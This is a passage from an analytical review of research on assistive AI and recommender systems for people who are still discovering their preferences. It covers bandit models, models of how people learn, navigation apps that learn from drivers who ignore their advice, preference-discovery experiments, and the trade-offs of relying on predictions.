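Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, extended the game to a person with a consistent bias. They modeled the bias with prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choice in which people give more weight to losses than to equal gains, and too much weight to small probabilities. A person with this bias tends to prefer a small, steady gain to a larger but more variable one.

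In this version, the robot can see what kind of result she got, such as a burnt coffee, but not what it was worth to her. It looks for values that would explain her past choices, given the bias, and then removes the bias before it chooses an arm. Koller and colleagues tested this with simulated people in two-armed games of 300 rounds.

| Which arm is better on average | Unbiased player | Biased person alone | Biased person with robot |
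|---|---|---|---|
| The risky one | 100.44 | 81.98 | 84.12 |
| The safe one | 155.94 | 161.41 | 159.18 |

When the risky arm was better, the robot closed only about an eighth of the gap between the biased person and the unbiased player, and the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). When the safe arm was better, her caution was an advantage, and the robot made her significantly worse off by removing it. The robot knew the exact strength of her bias, which no real assistant would know.

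Risk aversion also may not be an error. If she hates losing, a loss may actually hurt her more than an equal gain helps her. The extra two points from the risky arm would then be a gain by the experimenters' measure but not by hers.

### Fitting the learning rule to data

Rather than assume a learning rule, a robot could infer one from records of people learning. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, describe what a person currently believes or wants by a set of numbers θ_H. A function f_L gives the next value from her starting point and everything she has seen and done:

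θ_H(t + 1) = f_L(θ_H(0), states up to t + 1, her actions up to t).

The method represents f_L with a transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, which is trained to make people's recorded actions as probable as possible. It assumes that the person's actions are always noisily optimal given her current θ_H. The robot then plans with θ_H as part of the world state, so it can account for how its actions will affect what she learns.

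They tested this on people who were learning to steer a robot arm with hand gestures. The arm drifted to one side, and the participants had to learn to compensate. The data for f_L came from recordings of 12 people. Ten others then practised both alone and with a teaching robot, whose commands counted for half of each movement. The robot exaggerated the drift at first so that people would notice it sooner. Participants' commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones with the robot than alone, but they didn't feel that they had improved or that they understood the arm better. They made only three attempts of about a minute in each condition, which may have been too little time to notice any improvement.

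The robot knows about the arm's drift and the person doesn't, so there is a right answer to teach. Preferences are harder, and Tian and colleagues examined them only in simulation. In one example, a simulated person wants to move the arm to a cup in a straight line, but the robot knows that such grasps tend to fail and that approaching from above works better. The robot's reward depends on completing the task its own way with little intervention, and doesn't explicitly include changing her mind.

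The robot changed her mind anyway. It intervened strongly at the start because it would have less to correct once she wanted to approach from above. A robot that assumed her preference was fixed intervened more weakly, and eventually stopped intervening and carried out her commands.

Tian and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot knows best. In the example it does, and she arguably discovers a better route to something she wanted all along. But the method would work the same way if the robot were wrong about what was good for her. In the assistive bandit, the robot has no preference of its own to teach. It can give the person experience of an arm, but what she learns from it depends on the rewards.

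Tian and colleagues also warn about errors in the model of how people act. For example, if a person is short-sighted but the model assumes that she plans ahead, fitting the model to her choices will distort the learning rule, and the robot may influence her in ways that nobody intended. Their method also needs a lot of data, and in the user study they fitted a single model of an average learner to all 12 people. Pandya and colleagues' two groups suggest that such a model may suit neither kind of person.

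### Chan's later assessment

Lawrence Chan, first author on the assistive bandit paper, reviewed it in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*. The project started in 2017 because it seemed strange that assistance games assume people know their own reward function. It is hard to predict, for example, whether you will like durian without trying it. The original version covered tasks in which actions change the state of the world. After a conference rejected it, the researchers narrowed it to bandits, which made the theory much easier. Chan now thinks this removed most of what made the idea interesting.

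He also worries that the remaining setting may be too simple to matter. He thinks the main contribution is the result about copying a greedy learner, and that an experiment with real people would have made the paper much stronger. He adds that the paper never explains how to build a model of human learning into a practical algorithm, because it avoids the problem by training a network on simulated people.

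The objection that the model is too simple matters more for some results than others. It barely affects the result about copying, because a method that fails with two arms and a fixed θ can't be safe in every richer setting that includes this one as a special case. The positive results depend more on the simple setup. The robot can decode win-stay-lose-shift only because each reward is good or bad and belongs to a single pull. A woman who sleeps badly after a day with a new desk, a new chair and three coffees can't give such clear feedback on any of them. A bandit also doesn't fit Chan's more serious motivating example, a person who has to think for longer before she can tell whether a course of action is good, as with hard questions in ethics.

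The lack of human data is a larger problem, because the misspecification table shows how much depends on knowing how people learn. Pandya and colleagues provide some of that data. They found that people's strategies differed and shifted with the advice, which makes their learning harder to model. Tian and colleagues offer a practical way to model learning, but have tested it on people only for a physical skill. A designer without such data could use the ε-greedy assumption, which did well with the simulated learners, though nobody has shown that it suits real ones.

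Chan reports that almost no one in AI safety has built on the paper. He thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models, and the field turned to a cruder method, which trains a reward model on people's stated preferences and then trains the AI system to score well on it. Laidlaw and colleagues' work, which handled more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, weakens the claim that assistance games can't be scaled up. But the builders in that work could see the finished house. To assist someone who is still designing the house, the network would have to predict both what she currently believes she wants and what she will turn out to like.

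## Recommending to users who are still exploring

The robot in the assistive bandit can give someone a second day at a standing desk without being asked. A streaming service can only suggest another documentary, and if the viewer declines, neither she nor the service learns any more about how much she would enjoy one. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) study what a service can learn about such a viewer. They note that people on TikTok or Yelp don't start out knowing how much they value every option, and that few report how much they enjoyed what they chose. In their model, the service therefore sees only whether the user accepts each recommendation.

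### What an acceptance means

The service chooses among K categories, such as thrillers and documentaries. Each round has three steps:

1. The service recommends a category.
2. She accepts or refuses.
3. If she accepts, she receives a reward, which varies randomly around the category's true value, and updates her average for that category. The service doesn't see the reward.

She also keeps a confidence interval for each category, a range in which she thinks its true value lies. For category i, the interval is

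her average for i ± √(2α ln(ρn) / nᵢ),

where nᵢ is how often she has accepted that category and n is her total number of acceptances. The number α measures how readily she explores, and ρ lets her confidence drift over time within fixed limits. She refuses a category only if the top of its interval is no higher than the bottom of another category's.

For example, suppose α and ρ are both 1, and she has watched 64 thrillers with an average reward of 1 and 36 documentaries with an average of 0.3. Her interval for thrillers runs from 0.62 to 1.38, and her interval for documentaries reaches 0.81, so she accepts another documentary. If documentaries had averaged 0, their interval would reach only 0.51 and she would refuse.

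An acceptance therefore shows only that she hasn't ruled the category out. A refusal is more informative because it shows that she thinks something else is clearly better, although the service doesn't know what that is.

### Preparing her, then listening

The service's aim is to identify her best category with a probability of at least 1 − δ, using as few recommendations as possible. Yao and colleagues' algorithm, BAIR, has two phases. In the first, it builds up her experience:

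1. Go through all the categories repeatedly until she has refused each one once.
2. Then take the categories in turn and recommend each until she refuses it. When she has refused them all, start again.
3. Stop once she has accepted N₁ = (2K/δ)^(1/α) / ρ₀ recommendations in total, where ρ₀ is the lowest value ρ can take.

In the second phase, BAIR starts to act on her refusals:

4. Recommend the remaining category that she has accepted least often.
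5. Drop a category for good the first time she refuses it, and stop when only one is left.

BAIR doesn't eliminate anything in the first phase because early refusals are unreliable. With α and ρ at 1, the chance that a category's true value lies outside her interval after n acceptances is at most 2/n, which is 20 per cent after ten acceptances and 0.05 per cent after 4,000. With 20 categories and 4,000 acceptances, the chance that she leads the service to drop the best one is below 1 per cent, which is why N₁ is 4,000 for K = 20 and δ = 0.01.

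Yao and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, BAIR finds the best category within a number of recommendations on the order of

(K/δ)^(1/α) + K(K/δ)^(1/(2α)) √ln(K/δ) + (αK/Δ²) ln(K/(δΔ)),

where Δ is the difference in value between the best category and the next best. The first two terms count the acceptances and refusals in the first phase, and the third covers the second phase.

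In the standard version of this problem, a player can pull any arm and see the reward, and the number of pulls grows only with ln(1/δ), where δ is the risk of error. Reducing δ from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent therefore roughly triples the number of pulls. For a service whose viewer has an α of 1, the same reduction increases the leading term a hundredfold.

### One unlucky documentary

No algorithm can close this gap. Take a viewer who has watched so many thrillers that she knows what they are worth to her. Documentaries are slightly better on average, but the first one she watches is terrible. If its reward is d below the value of thrillers and α and ρ are 1, she will refuse a second documentary until √(2 ln n) exceeds d, which takes about e^(d²/2) acceptances. With normally distributed rewards and a standard deviation of 1, the figures are:

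| Shortfall of the first documentary (d) | Chance of a result this bad | Acceptances before she tries another |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 90 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 268,000 |

Worse luck is rarer, but she takes longer to recover from it. In each row, if the odds of the bad luck are 1 in N, the wait is roughly N/10. To keep the risk of a wrong conclusion below δ, the service has to wait for a number of acceptances proportional to 1/δ. If documentaries are much better than thrillers, such bad luck is less likely, but the wait still grows nearly as fast as 1/δ.

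Recommending documentaries more often doesn't help a viewer who wrongly thinks she dislikes them, because she refuses them and her estimate of how much she likes them doesn't change. Meanwhile, she gives exactly the same answers as a viewer who really does dislike documentaries. Yao and colleagues construct one viewer of each kind and prove that no algorithm can reliably tell them apart before about δ^(−1/α) acceptances.

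They attribute the gap to learning from her choices instead of her rewards. But the proof seems to depend more on her freedom to refuse. Even if she rated everything she watched, the service would have only one rating for documentaries, and one bad rating can't show whether she dislikes documentaries or picked a poor one. The robot in the assistive bandit doesn't see rewards either, but because it decides what she tries, it can do as well as the best bandit player if she follows win-stay-lose-shift.

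### How much the worst case matters

Yao and colleagues tested BAIR on 1,000 simulated problems for each setting. For comparison, they used Track-and-Stop, a leading algorithm for the standard problem, which treats her answers as if they were independent rewards. These are the results for 20 categories, with α = 1 and the best category ahead by 0.5:

| Allowed risk of error (δ) | Recommendations, BAIR | Recommendations, Track-and-Stop | Success, BAIR | Success, Track-and-Stop |
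|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,113 | 3,107 | 100% | 96.6% |
| 0.05 | 2,421 | 3,161 | 100% | 96.5% |
| 0.02 | 3,593 | 3,210 | 100% | 95.7% |
| 0.01 | 4,017 | 3,223 | 100% | 94.7% |

Track-and-Stop was faster when the target was strict, but it missed the 98 and 99 per cent targets. A simpler method recommended every category equally often and then chose the one the user had accepted most often. With the same number of recommendations as BAIR and δ at 0.1, it found the best category only 23 per cent of the time.

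BAIR's first phase seems longer than most problems require, given its perfect scores. With a less exploratory viewer (α = 0.8), 20 categories and δ = 0.01, BAIR needed 29,895 recommendations. With a much shorter first phase, it needed 1,651 and still found the best category 99.9 per cent of the time. The lower bound concerns the worst possible viewer, and randomly generated viewers are rarely that difficult. A service that can tolerate an occasional mistake could therefore use a much shorter first phase than the theorem specifies.

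BAIR also worked when the simulated viewer answered at random in 10 per cent of rounds. For this test, Yao and colleagues had it wait for several refusals before dropping a category. With 20 categories and δ at 0.1, it succeeded 96.6 per cent of the time after 2,939 recommendations, while Track-and-Stop needed 8,832 to succeed 95.9 per cent of the time.

### Answers that improve with experience

BAIR has to try every category, which is impractical for a large catalogue. In a second model, from *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022), an item's value is a weighted sum of its d features, θᵀa, where θ lists the viewer's weights and a lists the item's features. In each round, the service offers her two items. She picks one using her current estimate of θ, and only she sees the reward.

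The model doesn't specify how she learns. It assumes only that, with high probability, her error about an item in round t is at most proportional to

t^γ √(aᵀV⁻¹a),

where the matrix V summarises everything she has consumed, including before she joined the service. If every item had just one feature, the square root would equal 1/√n after n items of that kind. Someone who has seen 100 comedies and four documentaries could then be five times as wrong about documentaries as about comedies. The exponent γ describes how slowly she learns. It can be close to 0 for someone who estimates her preferences by linear regression. At ½, the growth of t^γ cancels the benefit of experience and her estimates need never converge. She may also favour or avoid unfamiliar items, and change her mind about this from round to round, as long as the effect stays within similar limits.

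Her mistakes therefore depend on what the service has shown her. If it begins with comedies, she learns to judge comedies and may undervalue a documentary that would suit her better. She turns it down, learns nothing about documentaries, and turns down the next one too. The service treats her choices as evidence that she prefers comedies and recommends more of them. Yao and colleagues call this a vicious circle.

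### Cutting away possible preferences

Their solution is easiest to follow for a viewer who already knows θ. Only the direction of θ affects her choices, so they fix its length at 1. The service then searches the space of possible preferences:

1. Enclose every value of θ that is still possible in an ellipsoid, starting with a ball of radius 1.
2. Choose a direction g in the plane of the ellipsoid's two longest axes, at a right angle to the line from the origin to its centre.
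3. Offer her the items g and −g. If she picks g, then gᵀθ can't be negative, which rules out half of the ellipsoid.
4. Draw the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half, and repeat.

With two features, θ is a direction on a circle, and a well-chosen comparison can halve the arc in which it lies. Ten comparisons narrow the arc to about a third of a degree. Progress is slower with more features because each new ellipsoid includes some of the space that her answer ruled out. With five features, the ellipsoid's volume shrinks by only about 10 per cent per comparison. Yao and colleagues prove that after T comparisons the error in θ is at most 2√(d − 1) exp(2/d − T/(2d²)), where d is the number of features, so with five features 320 comparisons are enough to reduce the error below 0.01.

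If she is still learning, her choice of g shows only that gᵀθ is greater than −m, where m is the largest error that her inexperience could cause. The service has to move the cut back by m so that it doesn't discard her true preferences. If m is more than 1/d of the ellipsoid's half-width in that direction, the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining region is no smaller than the old one, so her answer doesn't help the service narrow down her preferences.

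The service can calculate m before it asks, because m depends on what she has consumed and not on her answer. The full algorithm, RAES, uses it to choose between three actions:

- Cut: if m is at most 1/(kd) of the half-width, for some fixed k above 1, ask for the comparison and shrink the ellipsoid.
- Explore: if m is larger, offer two items that both give her experience of whatever she knows least about, and draw no conclusion from her choice.
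- Exploit: after T₀ rounds, recommend only the item that looks best.

With five features and k = 2, m can be at most a tenth of the half-width, so the service needs more accurate answers as the ellipsoid shrinks. Her error is inversely proportional to the square root of her experience, so halving m takes about four times as much experience.

A rough calculation gives the best number of exploration rounds, T₀. The loss during exploration is proportional to T₀, and the error in θ afterward is about T^γ/√T₀. The loss in each later round is proportional to the square of that error, because a slightly wrong θ still leads to an item that is nearly the best. The total loss over T rounds is therefore about T₀ + T × T^(2γ)/T₀, which is smallest when T₀ = T^(½ + γ).

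This matches the theorem Yao and colleagues prove, that regret is at most on the order of d²T^(½ + γ), apart from logarithmic factors. Over T = 10,000 rounds, T^(½ + γ) is 100 if γ is 0, 631 if it is 0.2 and 3,981 if it is 0.4. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of d√T, so for fast learners, RAES's regret grows with T at close to the lowest possible rate. Nobody has established the best rate for slow learners. RAES's guarantee requires a catalogue with an item close to almost any combination of features.

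### Baselines that ignore her learning

In simulations, Yao and colleagues compared RAES with three algorithms for learning from pairwise choices. Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent (DBGD) compares its current best item with a random variation and moves towards the variation if the user prefers it. Doubler and Sparring turn the comparisons into ordinary bandit problems. Some simulated users started with plenty of experience of every feature, while others had a hundred times as much experience of one feature as of another.

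RAES had the lowest regret overall. Doubler and Sparring did badly even with experienced users, because the bandit algorithms inside them are designed for random noise. DBGD did acceptably with experienced users who learned quickly, but its regret rose sharply with unevenly experienced users, because it does nothing to improve their judgement where that judgement is weakest.

That last contrast is the best evidence that preparing the user helps, because it holds the algorithm constant and varies only her experience. The overall ranking is weaker evidence because the simulated users behaved exactly as RAES assumes, each result is an average of ten runs on a single problem, and neither paper includes an experiment with people.

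### What early variety costs her

Yao and colleagues conclude that a recommender should show people a wide range of items so that their later choices are informed. This gives the viewer worse recommendations at first. The service learns most from pairs that it expects her to find equally mediocre. In one test, the period reserved for cutting and exploring took up 1,500 of 10,000 rounds. In the simulations, the best item is worth 1 to her. When the service offers two opposite items, g and −g, their values cancel, so the pair always adds 2 to regret, as much as two items worth nothing. Regret somewhat overstates her loss, since it counts both items and she consumes only the one she prefers.

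BAIR's drawback is harder to see because its goal doesn't include her enjoyment along the way. With 20 categories and δ at 0.1, she refused only about 2 per cent of its recommendations, but she would have accepted anything she hadn't ruled out. The 4,017 recommendations it needed at δ = 0.01 would take 11 years at one film a day, or 40 days at a hundred short videos a day.

She can't leave in either model. In the second, she can't even refuse both items, which is how the service ensures she gets varied experience and avoids the problem of the unlucky documentary. A real viewer could cancel her subscription during the dull first weeks, before the service had learned enough to make up for them.

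### Viewers and services that don't fit

Both papers assume that θ never changes. Wang and Putrevu's *Personalizing Recommendations for a Learning User*, a write-up of a talk by Hongning Wang, a co-author of both papers, says that customers of the grocery service Instacart may change their preferences as they see more recommendations. If that means only that their estimates improve, the models apply. But if a viewer acquires a taste for documentaries, RAES may already have cut her new θ out of its ellipsoid, which never grows again. Boredom causes a similar problem for BAIR. If she refuses a category because she has just seen too much of it, BAIR drops it permanently.

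The service also needs a rough idea of how she explores and learns. With 20 categories and δ at 0.05, BAIR's first phase needs 28 acceptances if α is 2, 800 if it is 1 and about 4,250 if it is 0.8. The service never observes α, so it risks either wasting her time or trusting her too soon. RAES needs upper limits on her errors. In round 1,000, assuming a γ of 0.2 instead of 0 makes the allowed errors four times as large, so the service needs about 16 times as much experience from her before it will use the same comparison. If it assumes too small a γ, it may rule out her true preferences.

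BAIR also relies on her willingness to try things again. If α were 0, her intervals would have no width and she would refuse anything with a lower average than her favourite. She would behave like the greedy learner who abandoned her standing desk after one bad day, and no number of recommendations would be enough. The formula for her intervals also implies that watching more thrillers makes her more willing to give documentaries another chance, whereas real viewers may become more set in their habits.

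Finally, both papers assume that the service should choose for her and that it aims to help her find what she likes best. A company that earns money each time she accepts a recommendation has less reason to do that. In the first model, she judges every recommendation against what she has already tried. If the company makes more from thrillers and never shows her a documentary, she will keep accepting thrillers, and her record will look like that of someone who tried everything and liked thrillers best.

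## Predicting what people will like instead of letting them find out

At one film a day, an algorithm that gets a viewer to try every category could take 11 years to identify her favourite. A recommender could save her most of that time by learning from people who already know the options and then telling her what to choose. *Deviation-Based Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021) studies how a recommender could learn from such people without seeing their ratings or how satisfied they were.

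Their main example is a navigation app. Suppose rocks sometimes fall on a canyon road, so local drivers avoid it and it is usually empty. An app that uses only traffic data will recommend the road. Visitors will follow the advice into danger, but local drivers will ignore it. Since the app has better information about today's traffic than they do, their refusal is a sign that its map is missing something, and the app can correct the map before anyone has an accident.

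### Two roads and a flawed map

In the model, drivers arrive one at a time and choose between two roads. The main road counts as worth 0, and the canyon road is worth xθ + z. Here θ stands for the canyon road's lasting qualities, such as its surface and its rocks. It is the same for everyone, and every driver knows it, but the app knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. The number x describes the trip, and both the driver and the app see it. The number z describes today's traffic, and only the app sees it. Each trip has four steps:

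1. The app observes x and z and sends the driver a short message.
2. She works out what the message implies about traffic. (The model assumes that she knows the app's rule for choosing messages.)
3. She takes whichever road she expects to be better.
4. The app sees which road she took, but not how the trip went, and narrows its range for θ if it can.

The app can recommend the worse road if it follows the obvious rule of choosing whichever road looks better with θ at the midpoint of the app's range. Suppose the app has narrowed θ to between 0.2 and 0.8, so the midpoint is 0.5, while the true value is 0.3. On a trip with x = 1 and z = −0.4, the app estimates the canyon road's value as 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and recommends it. The road's true value is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the main road would have been better.

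The driver can't tell, because the recommendation shows her only that z is above −0.5. The average of all such values is about 0.51, so she expects the canyon road to be worth 0.3 + 0.51 = 0.81 and takes it. She would have taken it for any θ above −0.51, so the app learns nothing from her choice. It would also have learned nothing if it had recommended the main road, because she would have followed that advice for any θ below 1.14.

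Learning stalls once the app's map is fairly good, because its knowledge of traffic then outweighs the remaining error, and even a driver who knows the road perfectly does best to obey the app. She will overrule it only on an unusual trip, when a very large positive or negative x makes the error big enough. Komiyama and Noda prove that when the range has a small width w, the chance that a trip narrows it is at most exp(−C/w), for a constant C. Halving the width squares this limit, so 1 in 100 would become 1 in 10,000. Meanwhile each driver loses, on average, an amount proportional to the square of the app's error, and total regret grows almost in proportion to the number of trips.

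### The value of not recommending anything

Komiyama and Noda's solution is to add a third message, "on the fence", which the app sends when the two roads look nearly equal, for instance when its estimate for the canyon road is within 0.15 of zero. In the example, this happens when z is between −0.65 and −0.35. The driver then knows that z is about −0.5, so she values the canyon road at about 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and takes the main road, which is the better choice. The app learns that θ is below about 0.5, which halves the range of possible values.

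The message works because its traffic information is precise enough for her to choose using what she knows about the road. Withholding a recommendation also does little harm, since the app does so only when it predicts that the two roads will be about equally good.

The margin for sending this message should shrink along with the range. The app is then undecided in a share of trips proportional to w, so a big improvement comes about once every 1/w trips. The loss per trip is proportional to w², so the loss between improvements is proportional to w. Each improvement reduces w by at least a sixth, so these losses shrink at least as fast as the terms of the series 1 + 5/6 + (5/6)² + …, which adds up to 6. Total regret therefore stays below a fixed limit, however many drivers use the app.

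In simulations with 10,000 drivers, total regret averaged 11.82 with two messages and 0.127 with three. A more elaborate two-message rule, which sacrifices early drivers' interests to learn θ quickly, had a regret of 3.23. For a given range, having a third message also cut the current driver's expected loss to between a half and two thirds of what it would have been under the best two-message rule. But most of the improvement came from faster learning. When the range was 0.75 wide, an average trip narrowed it by 7.6 per cent with three messages and by 0.4 per cent with two.

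The simulated losses are small in both cases. A regret of 11.82 is about 0.001 per trip, and the two roads typically differ by around 1. But a real hazard could do far more harm than the model's evenly spread errors, and nobody would see it in the app's statistics. Komiyama and Noda warn companies not to judge a recommender by how often users follow it, because users may follow it blindly when it has left out something they know.

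The drivers in the model know θ exactly and never make a mistake. A visitor on her second day would be guessing, and if the app treated her guess as knowledge, it could permanently rule out the true value. The app therefore has to identify experts, such as residents who drive often, learn from them, and advise everyone else. This is reasonable for falling rocks, which are bad for every driver, but less so for hobbies, because θ differs from person to person and other people's choices are weaker evidence about what a newcomer would enjoy.

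### Ten weeks and a new hobby

Suppose a woman has ten weeks left before she moves away, and her weekly swim is worth 5 to her. She could take up climbing instead, which is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8 a week to her. She would find out which after one week of climbing.

If she never tries it, she gets 50. If she tries it and likes it, she gets 80. If she tries it and dislikes it, she gets nothing in the first week and 45 from swimming in the other nine. Trying once is worth (80 + 45)/2 = 62.5 on average. *Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017) gives a general theory of this trade-off between enjoying something now and learning about it for later.

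Now suppose an app predicts whether she will like climbing and is right with probability q. She climbs only if the app predicts that she will like it, and goes back to swimming if it was wrong. Her average is

½ [80q + 50(1 − q)] + ½ [50q + 45(1 − q)] = 47.5 + 17.5q.

This is more than 62.5 only if q is above about 0.86. Even a perfect prediction yields only 65, because it spares her at most a 50% chance of wasting one week. A wrong prediction that she would dislike climbing leaves her 30 worse off.

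More generally, let T be the number of weeks left and L the loss from a bad trial, compared with swimming throughout. Wrongly skipping climbing costs her 3T, and wrongly trying it costs her L. Following the prediction beats both trying regardless and never trying if q is above

max(3T, L) / (3T + L).

| Weeks left (T) | Loss from a bad trial (L) | Never trying | Trying once | Accuracy the app needs |
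|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 10.5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 62.5 | 0.86 |
| 52 | 5 | 260 | 335.5 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 20 | 50 | 55 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 90 | 50 | 20 | 0.75 |

With a year ahead of her, she should try climbing unless the app predicts she'll dislike it and is almost never wrong. If she needs four dull weeks to be sure she dislikes it, L is 20, and an accuracy of 0.6 is enough to make the app's advice worth following. When L is 30, the two mistakes are equally bad, and any prediction better than a coin toss is worth following. If a bad trial could injure her (L = 90), she wouldn't try climbing without advice, and the app again has to be more accurate for its encouragement to be worth following.

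Predictions are more useful when most of the options are bad. Suppose she has only a 10 per cent chance of liking any new hobby. With ten weeks left and an L of 5, a trial loses her 1.5 on average. If an app with an accuracy of 0.8 recommends one of these hobbies, the chance that she will like it rises to 31 per cent, and a trial then gains her about 5.8 on average. The same app would be too inaccurate to follow in the original example, but here it helps her choose what to try. She still has to try the hobby to find out whether she likes it.

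### What people leave untried

People may also need a prediction because they give up too soon. In *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019), 646 people played an online game in which they spent a budget on bread and ten imaginary fruits to earn points worth real money. Bread was always available and worth 65 points, but not every fruit was on sale in every round. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, which differed from player to player. Players saw only a rough guess of a fruit's value until they bought one unit, which revealed the true value.

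In 10-round games, 16 per cent of players tried every fruit, as did 50 per cent in 20-round games. Leaving a fruit untried was not always a mistake, since trying one that looks bad means giving up bread. But in the 20-round games, only 58 per cent of players tried every fruit that was better for them than bread, and three quarters tried nothing new in the last five rounds.

Their remaining errors were mostly underestimates. A player who guessed too high was likely to buy the fruit and discover the mistake, but one who guessed too low left the fruit alone and didn't correct her guess. The average error was close to zero in the first round, but by the twentieth, players undervalued the fruits they had never tried by an average of 15 points.

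Players in the longer games earned only 95 per cent of the maximum in the last round. Delaney and colleagues attribute the shortfall to undiscovered preferences, but part of it must have been carelessness, because in 21 per cent of all choices players bought an item they knew was worth less than another on sale, having tried both.

Better guesses helped only a little. When the guesses could be off by up to 49 points instead of 25, average earnings over the whole game fell from 87.6 to 86.3 per cent of the maximum. Players could correct a guess by spending one unit of their budget, which probably explains the small difference. Trying out a job or a house takes much longer. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) predicts that people will learn less about things that are expensive, rare or available only in large amounts, and that their choices may stop changing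 without ever matching their true preferences.

The experiment tests how much people are willing to try, but not whether they have preferences to discover, because the researchers assigned the values. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott argued that people do have such preferences. Sugden (2024) explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that, under Plott's "discovered preference hypothesis", everyone has coherent underlying preferences and will come to act on them in unfamiliar choices, given enough practice and incentive.

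Sugden and several colleagues tested this and found that people often kept violating the standard theory of rational choice under risk even after repeated, paid experience. A person may still be able to discover whether she likes climbing, since she can like it consistently and be inconsistent about gambles. But we can't rely on experience to produce consistent preferences. When it doesn't, the accuracy of a prediction is hard to define, because the person's answer depends on how and when somebody asks.

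### Suggestions for people who can't say what they want

*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026) studies social media users who are bored with their feeds but don't know what to ask for. In preliminary interviews, nine of 12 people described this problem. One said, "I can't search for a hobby I haven't heard of."

Their system, RED-REC, waits until the user has scrolled past about 20 posts. It then tells her what she has been looking at, for example that 75 per cent of her feed is food and fashion but she tends to pause on travel posts. It offers a few options to click, such as more travel or a surprise, and asks at most one further question. After that, it gradually mixes the new material into her feed.

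In the main experiment, 28 people browsed feeds in which two categories out of 14 made up about 80 per cent of the posts. Everyone used a plain feed and a feed with a search box. Half then used RED-REC, and the other half used a chat assistant that had the same language model and waited for them to start the conversation.

| | Plain feed | Search | Chat that waits | RED-REC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
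| Categories browsed in 15 minutes | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| Seconds until first unfamiliar category | 412 | 198 | 247 | 89 |

The RED-REC group also reported a stronger sense of agency than the chat group (5.4 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale), so guidance didn't make them feel passive. The two groups rated their control about the same, although with 14 people in each group the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

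Xie and Qi attribute the results to the AI speaking first, but their comparison can't establish this because RED-REC also described the user's habits and gave her options to click. The chat that waited for the user to speak did neither, and it might have done as well with the same options. The study lasted one session, used a fixed set of 320 posts, and measured how widely people browsed and how they felt about it, so it can't show whether anyone acquired a lasting interest.

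RED-REC does have an advantage over an app that decides for her. It predicts what she might like, but she chooses whether to look, and she may find that the prediction was wrong.

### Arguments for the shortcut

The simplest argument for prediction is that it saves time. For one hobby it saves at most half a wasted week on average, but a person faces thousands of such choices, and nobody can try every film or neighbourhood. But predictions depend on somebody's experience, and if everyone waited for advice, an app would have nobody to learn from. Locals can supply that experience for roads with little extra effort, because they drive there anyway, but predicting whether someone will like climbing also requires evidence about that person.

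Avoiding harm is a stronger reason. No one should have to be hit by a rock to learn that a road is dangerous, and some experiences, such as trying an addictive drug for the first time, can't be undone. Still, the app can prevent most of this harm without choosing for the user. It could tell a visitor that local drivers avoid the canyon road and let her decide.

A recommender can also suggest things she would never have found or would have wrongly dismissed. The players who undervalued untried fruits by 15 points needed someone to point those fruits out. But this only justifies predicting that she will like something. If the app wrongly predicts that she would like climbing, she finds out in a week, but a wrong prediction that she wouldn't like it confirms the kind of pessimism that experience never corrects.

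### Arguments against it

The most serious objection rests on that asymmetry. In the ten-week example, she loses 3.5 on average by using an app with an accuracy of 0.8 instead of a perfect one. Of this, 3 comes from hobbies she would have liked but never tried, and 0.5 from bad trials. She therefore never notices six sevenths of the loss, and neither does a company that counts how often she follows the app's advice.

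The app could look for these errors by occasionally suggesting something it predicts she will dislike. At an accuracy of 0.9, she would lose 1.5 on average from each such trial, so testing one discouraging prediction in twenty would mean an average loss of less than 0.1 per prediction. This is a reasonable way to find mistakes when a bad trial wastes only a week, but it would be reckless to test a warning about rocks this way.

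Someone who always follows predictions may also lose the skill of judging for herself, or never acquire it. The evidence for this is thin. Xie and Qi cite a study by Drosos and colleagues in which passive help from an AI dampened critical thinking and challenges from the AI helped to restore it, but that study concerned office work. She also may not need the skill if the predictions are good, and could spend the time on choices that matter more to her. But Komiyama and Noda's app improves only because some drivers know the road well enough to overrule it. If newcomers rely on the app from their first day, they never learn the road well enough to overrule it when a new hazard appears.

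Dependence is a separate problem, since even a person with excellent judgement may leave all her choices to one service for years. If its predictions then get worse, she has little experience of alternatives to compare them with. People depend on doctors and restaurant critics without much harm, but they can usually get a second opinion. She would be safer if she could take her records to another service, and safer still if she also kept trying some things without advice.

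Finally, she may value finding out for herself, apart from the result. In the ten-week example, a perfect prediction gains her only 2.5 over trying, which equals half a week's swimming. If she values the discovery more than that, she is better off without the prediction. She may well value it that much for climbing but not for choosing a mattress.

An assistant could ask her which choices she wants to make for herself. In emails that Sugden published, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that people have preferences about the conditions in which they decide, such as having time to reflect, and often feel that some of their choices express their "true self" better than others. Sugden doubts that these judgements are any more stable than the choices themselves. If he is right, she might ask for a prediction when she is tired on Friday evening and wish on Sunday that she had tried the climbing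 wall.

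## A shopping assistant for customers without settled preferences

A person's answer can depend on the form of a question as well as the day it is asked. Psychologists showed that people can give opposite answers to two equivalent questions about a gamble.

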